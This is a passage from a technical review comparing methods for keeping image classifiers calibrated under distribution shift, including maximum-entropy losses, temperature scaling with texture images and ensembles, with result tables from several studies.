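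The ResNet-50 results also show why the missing temperatures matter. Cross-entropy with a single fitted temperature was better calibrated than the MaxEnt loss, scaled or unscaled, on CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, but worse on CIFAR-10-C. Label smoothing of 5%, an equally simple change, gave an ECE of 11.1% on CIFAR-100-C and 14.0% on TinyImageNet-C, also better than either version of the MaxEnt loss. With the DenseNet-121, the MaxEnt loss beat both simple methods on the CIFAR sets. The 36.2% for scaled cross-entropy on TinyImageNet-C is suspect. The same temperature raised ECE on clean images from 8.3% to 15.0%, so something probably went wrong when fitting it.

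On clean CIFAR-10 images, the MaxEnt loss had an ECE between 1.1% and 1.4% across four networks, compared with 3.5% to 4.6% for cross-entropy. Its gains on corrupted images therefore did not come with marked underconfidence on clean ones. On clean TinyImageNet images, the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 7.8% with the MaxEnt loss and 1.9% with FLSD-53. Training was only slightly slower with the MaxEnt loss, at 12 seconds per epoch compared with 10 for cross-entropy.

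The baseline networks in the two studies differ greatly in calibration. With cross-entropy, ECE on CIFAR-100-C was 10.2% for Neo and colleagues and about 40% for Zhang and colleagues, although accuracy was similar (52.5% against 48.4% and 51.0%). This gap of some 30 points is probably due to differences in architecture and training rather than the choice of corruptions (19 types in one study and 15 in the other). By comparison, switching from focal loss to the MaxEnt loss changed ECE by only a few points in most of these tests. An improvement over one group's baseline may therefore be a poor guide to what another group will get.

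### Graph networks and combined methods

In a two-page student abstract, Neo tried the mean form on graph neural networks. Neo turned each face in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into a graph whose nodes are facial landmarks, such as points around the eyes and mouth, and trained a network to recognise several attributes at once. The graphs in the shifted test set had a different number of nodes and edges. Focal loss improved calibration over cross-entropy by roughly 10%, and the MaxEnt loss added about 5%. Precision was similar for all three losses. The abstract shows these results only as learning curves, without a table or error bars.

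It is puzzling that focal loss improved calibration. Neo found that the graph networks were underconfident with cross-entropy, and focal loss normally lowers confidence further, so it should have made calibration worse. The abstract does not explain why it helped, and a single home-made dataset is not enough to determine why.

Neo and Chen (2025), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Deep Neural Network Calibration*, combined seven calibration methods, including the MaxEnt loss, into a single training procedure. They also reran the methods individually, and the MaxEnt loss did less well than in the 2024 results. On clean TinyImageNet images, its ECE was 18.2%, while five other training methods had between 5.0% and 10.3%. On the corrupted images, its ECE was 12.6%, computed with equally filled bins. The larger error on clean images suggests that the network was strongly underconfident on them.

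The rerun on FMoW gave an error of 20.0% by the same measure, with an uncertainty of 9.9 points over three runs. The 2024 paper had reported an ECE of 5.6% for the mean form, with a standard error of 0.5. The two measures differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap, so the original gain on satellite images either was due to chance or depended on details of training. The Camelyon17 result was 12.3% both times.

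Within the combined procedure, the MaxEnt loss mattered more than four other components on CIFAR-100-C, but less than those four on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, the ECE was 15.3% without the MaxEnt loss and between 12.4% and 12.7% when one of the four was left out instead. On CIFAR-10-C, the corresponding figures were 7.6% and between 8.0% and 10.1%. Removing an adaptive form of label smoothing left the network better calibrated than removing any other component did, and the final version of the procedure omits it.

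## Independent comparisons of calibration methods under real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks to find out which existing methods keep a classifier calibrated when the images come from new scanners, hospitals or places. They had no method of their own to promote, whereas Neo and colleagues were presenting the MaxEnt loss and Zhang and colleagues a rival to it. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test the MaxEnt loss. The most similar method they tested was entropy regularisation, which has no constraints based on class numbers.

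### Eight tasks and five losses

The eight tasks cover several kinds of shift:

| Task | What changes after training | Classes | Balanced classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | kinds of animal within each class | 17 | yes |
| Entity30 | kinds of animal or object within each class | 30 | yes |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | hospital and tissue stain | 2 | yes |
| Chest X-rays | scanner, patients and disease frequency | 2 | no |
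| Retinal photographs | camera, patients and disease frequency | 5 | no |
| Mammograms (EMBED) | scanner | 4 | no |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | location and frequency of each animal | 182 | no |
| DomainNet | photographs replaced by paintings, sketches and other styles; class frequencies | 345 | no |

Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch on each task and also fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. The five training losses were cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) describes both label smoothing and focal loss as cross-entropy with a maximum-entropy term added. On that reading, only plain cross-entropy falls outside the maximum-entropy family, though focal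 loss is related to that form only by an inequality.

The researchers used the same penalty strengths on every task, λ = 0.05 for label smoothing and β = 0.1 for the entropy reward. They chose the values that gave the best average calibration on familiar data. They did not tune them on shifted data because developers do not have that data in advance.

### The best raw probabilities

Without any correction after training, combining entropy regularisation with label smoothing gave the best calibration under shift. Among networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither penalty did this consistently on its own. Accuracy was similar for all five losses, so the gain came mainly from changes in the confidences.

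The formulas suggest why the two penalties work better together. The pull of the entropy reward fades as a prediction becomes nearly certain. Label smoothing keeps the network away from that region, so the reward continues to have an effect. For a perfectly clear image from one of 17 classes, these are the confidences at which each loss is lowest:

| Loss | Best confidence |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 |
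| Entropy regularisation, β = 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Label smoothing, λ = 0.05 | 0.953 |
| Both | 0.912 |

Separately, the penalties lower the best confidence by 0.001 and 0.047. Together they lower it by 0.088.

However, label smoothing alone would also give 0.912 if λ were about 0.09. The combination may have won because it limits confidence more strongly, and stronger label smoothing might have done as well. The study tested each penalty at only one strength, so its results cannot separate this effect from any benefit of combining the penalties.

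The advantage was a little smaller for fine-tuned foundation models. The combination gave the best raw calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but it worsened calibration on familiar data for about half of those six.

### What remains after post-hoc calibration

The case for special losses was weaker once Roschewitz and colleagues applied a post-hoc correction, because no loss then consistently beat cross-entropy. Developers who can correct the probabilities after training therefore have little reason to change the loss, and the researchers advise against it.

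This comparison somewhat favours the corrections, because temperature scaling fits a new temperature for every network, while the losses used the same settings whether a task had two classes or 345. Tuning λ and β on each task's familiar validation images would have been fairer and required no shifted data.

The method of Kalampalikis and colleagues falls between the two approaches. They train with ordinary cross-entropy but give the final classification layer a smaller learning rate than the rest of the network, so that this layer acts as the calibrator. On in-distribution images of house numbers and from the two CIFAR datasets, variants of this method generally matched or beat the corresponding post-hoc corrections, without a second round of fitting.

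### Temperature scaling with unrelated images

The most effective corrections for single networks used a few images that had nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz and colleagues took these from a public collection of photographs of textures. For temperature scaling, the procedure has three steps:

1. Add the texture photographs to the familiar validation images, about one for every ten.
2. Give each texture photograph a uniform label, with a probability of 1/K for every class.
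3. Choose the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy on the combined set.

Suppose a two-class network gives all its predictions a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 95% of familiar images. Ordinary temperature scaling leaves it alone, with T = 1. Now add one texture photograph for every ten familiar images, and suppose the network is just as confident about the textures. The best confidence for the combined set is

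(10 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.5)/11 = 0.91,

which requires a temperature of about 1.28. If accuracy on shifted images is 0.85, the network's overconfidence on them falls from 0.10 to 0.06. On familiar images, it is now underconfident by 0.04.

A single temperature applies equally to the textures and all other images, so the textures can only change confidence everywhere. This may be why their appearance hardly mattered. The same textures helped with both animal photographs and mammograms, although they resemble mammograms far less than they resemble animal photographs.

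The size of the effect depends on details unrelated to the shift the model will face. With ten classes instead of two, the best confidence in the example would be 0.87, because the uniform label would then assign each class a probability of 0.1. The best number of textures also varied between tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues chose 10% because, for most tasks and corrections, no other amount they tried improved calibration on one kind of data without harming it on the other. They did not compare the method with simply raising every fitted temperature by a fixed percentage, which would show whether the textures do anything beyond raising the temperature.

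On five of the eight tasks (Living17, Entity30, tumours, chest X-rays and retinal photographs), methods that were better calibrated under shift tended to be worse calibrated on familiar images. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often shifted images will occur and how harmful overconfident errors are.

### Energy and distance from familiar images

More elaborate methods give each input its own temperature. Kim and Kwon introduced energy-based calibration in 2024 and reported the best results of any post-hoc method on corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images. It starts from a quantity called the energy of the logits:

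E(z) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities but have an energy of −5.41, so the energy contains information that the softmax discards.

The method fits one bell curve, P₁, to the energies of correctly classified validation images. It fits another, P₂, to the energies of misclassified and unrelated images. The temperature for a new input is then

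T(z) = T₀ − θ₁P₁(E(z)) + θ₂P₂(E(z)),

where T₀ is the ordinary fitted temperature. When both weights are positive, an energy typical of correct predictions lowers the temperature and an energy typical of errors raises it. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ are those with the smallest squared error between predictions and labels. The label for an unrelated image is a row of zeros, which no softmax output can match. The uniform prediction comes closest.

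Earlier tests had compared energy-based calibration, which uses unrelated images, with corrections that did not use them. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore gave unrelated images of textures to the other methods too, and also ran energy-based calibration without them. Under shift, the methods with textures did significantly better than those without, but did not differ significantly from one another. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based calibration. Most of the improvement seems to come from the unrelated images rather than the energy formula.

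The maximum-entropy losses fare better in the same statistical analysis. Raw probabilities from networks trained with both entropy regularisation and label smoothing did not differ significantly from those of any correction that used textures. This suggests that the loss can be a reasonable substitute when post-hoc calibration is impractical, although it does not prove that the two approaches are equally good.

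Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusts the temperature for each input according to how unusual its features are. It measures the distance from those features to the nearest familiar examples at several layers of the network, then combines the distances into a single adjustment. The method is meant to lower confidence on inputs far from familiar data, and it can be added to another post-hoc method.

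In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, this method helped considerably on mammograms, but with some corrections it made calibration worse on tumour images. It had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. The method can help only when shifted images look unusual in the network's features, which is not always the case.

### Why the advice changes for ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three randomly chosen networks were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, regardless of the correction used. They got the best results overall by fine-tuning foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each, and then averaging their probabilities.

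Textures, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles worse. The reason probably lies in what averaging does to confidence. If pᵢₖ is the probability that network i gives to class k, then

maxₖ averageᵢ(pᵢₖ) ≤ averageᵢ(maxₖ pᵢₖ).

The ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the top class. Ensembling usually raises accuracy, so if every member is calibrated, the ensemble will usually be underconfident.

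Suppose three networks each have an accuracy and average confidence of 0.80 on familiar images. Their ensemble might have an accuracy of 0.84 and a confidence of 0.76. On shifted images, each member has an accuracy of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.75. The members disagree more often on these images, and the ensemble has an accuracy of 0.64 and a confidence of 0.65. Averaging removes nearly all the overconfidence. Textures would lower confidence further and make the ensemble underconfident on shifted images too.

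This also explains why the order of averaging and temperature scaling matters. If developers average first and then fit a temperature on familiar images, the fit raises confidence from 0.76 to 0.84. This improves calibration on familiar images but makes the ensemble overconfident under shift again. Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling before averaging was better for shifted images, while scaling afterwards was better for familiar ones on most tasks.

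*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large comparison of Bayesian methods by Seligmann and colleagues, had a similar result. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, it found that ensembles improved robustness under shift more than any single Bayesian method. Results from other studies conflict on whether ensembles are better calibrated in general. The inequality above may explain some of the conflict, since averaging improves the calibration of overconfident networks but can worsen that of networks that are already calibrated.

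### When a temperature fitted on familiar images helps

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studies a shift in which the pictures look normal but show new varieties of the trained classes. For example, a network might learn "animal" from birds and cats and then have to classify a deer.

Across four datasets and up to five architectures, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points on the new varieties, but confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. Su and colleagues then corrupted the familiar images until a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the new varieties. Corruption lowered its confidence by 17.3 points on average, while the new varieties lowered it by 9.9. Tests on corrupted images may therefore underestimate overconfidence on ordinary-looking images with unfamiliar content.

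Ordinary temperature scaling helped, but by very different amounts, whereas it did nothing for the cloudy satellite images of Lehmann and colleagues. The table shows average ECE in percent. The first four rows are for the ResNet-50 of Su and colleagues, and the last two are for the encoders of Lehmann and colleagues at cloud severity 3:

| Data or encoders | Familiar images, uncorrected | Shifted images, uncorrected | Shifted images, scaled |
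|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 broad classes | 2.5 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 | 26.5 | 18.7 |
| Living-17 | 4.5 | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| iNaturalist | 10.3 | 19.3 | 8.3 |
| Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 3.4 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| General-purpose encoders | 3.8 | 24.1 | 25.1 |

In Su and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling helped most where the network was already badly calibrated on familiar images. It cut calibration error on new varieties by 57% on iNaturalist but only 18% on ImageNet. This makes sense because a temperature fitted on familiar images can only correct the overconfidence that appears there. The satellite-image classifiers had little overconfidence to correct on clean images. Their fitted temperatures must have been close to one on average, since clearly higher temperatures would have reduced their severe overconfidence under shift.

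Su and colleagues also tried vector scaling, a more flexible correction with separate parameters for each class. On Living-17, its error on new varieties was 25.3%, higher than with the single temperature, probably because it fitted the familiar images too closely. A temperature fitted on the new varieties closed most of the gap, but using it requires knowing which inputs are new.

The network's own outputs were poor at identifying those inputs. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images flagged only 6% to 16% of the new varieties. A measure based on distances between features did slightly worse than chance because it tended to rank the new varieties as less unusual than familiar images. Living17 and Entity30 involve the same kind of shift, which may be why density-aware calibration had so little effect on them.

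These results also raise a problem for the reasoning behind the MaxEnt loss. Neo and colleagues expect predictions to move towards the class frequencies as inputs get further from the training data. But if a network does not detect that a deer is unfamiliar, nothing would make it less confident about the deer than about a cat. A loss can still lower confidence on every image, but it cannot lower confidence specifically on the deer.

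When Su and colleagues increased the number of training varieties per class from one to four while keeping the number of images the same, the gap in ECE between new and familiar varieties shrank from 31 to 23 points.

### Other remedies for satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues used artificial corruptions, not natural shifts, but they also compared temperature scaling with two costlier alternatives.

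One was an ensemble of five linear classifiers on the same encoder. It reduced ECE somewhat at cloud severity 3 but left most of the error. For one satellite encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 and raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. This is a weak test of ensembles in general, because the five classifiers receive identical features and minimise the same convex loss, so there is little to make their predictions differ. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged separately trained networks, which can differ much more.

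The other alternative was a Gaussian process, which replaces a single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers that fit the training data. When these classifiers disagree about an input, their average prediction is less confident. The Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. It was also harder to train, and an earlier version was unstable for several encoders.

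Lehmann and colleagues investigated why encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than general-purpose ones. They compared each encoder's features before and after corruption, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the arrangement of images in feature space is unchanged. The score averaged 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. If corruption barely changes the features, the logits and confidence will barely change either, even when the prediction becomes wrong.

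The evidence is only correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident. Still, the evidence suggests that pretraining can improve or worsen calibration under shift. In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and a comparison at equal model size suggested that pretraining was the cause.

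### The MaxEnt loss on natural shifts

Zhang and colleagues also tested the mean form of the MaxEnt loss on three WILDS datasets. All figures are ECE in percent:

| Training loss | Camelyon17 | Scaled | iWildCam | Scaled | FMoW | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.2 | 6.2 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 41.9 | 5.7 |
| Label smoothing, 5% | 8.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 33.6 | 6.9 |
| FLSD-53 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 28.7 | 4.1 |
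| Dual focal loss | 2.7 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| MaxEnt loss, mean form | 4.0 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 4.9 |

The pattern is similar to what Roschewitz and colleagues found for other losses. Before scaling, models trained with the MaxEnt loss were much better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy on all three datasets. After scaling, their advantage shrank to 3.5 points on Camelyon17 and less than one point on the other two. On FMoW, the MaxEnt loss gave a calibration error of 30.7% before scaling, far above the 5.6% that Neo and colleagues reported.

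Dual focal loss, which uses no class frequencies, had a lower ECE than the MaxEnt loss in five of the six columns. The exception was iWildCam after scaling, where the MaxEnt loss was lower by only about half a point. Constraints based on class frequencies should matter most on iWildCam, because some of its animals are much more common than others. Classwise ECE should reveal better agreement with the frequency of each animal, but before scaling it was 0.196% for both cross-entropy and the MaxEnt loss. These results give little evidence that the constraints themselves contribute much.

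In the study by Su and colleagues, as in the tests on financial text, the shift also made confidence worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. On three datasets, the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one fell by 0.15 to 0.18 for new varieties. A single temperature cannot fix this in a two-class problem because it never changes the ranking of the confidences, and with more classes it can change the ranking only slightly. The Brier score mixes this effect with accuracy, so researchers would have to report separately how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones to show that a maximum-entropy loss does more than lower confidence.

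The tasks chosen by Roschewitz and colleagues would also be a demanding test of the MaxEnt constraints. On the three tasks with balanced classes, the published constraints have no effect. On four others, the class frequencies change, so the constraints are wrong for the new data. The remaining task uses mammograms, with unequal classes and a change mainly in the scanner. Its four classes are grades of breast density, so even the average class number is meaningful.
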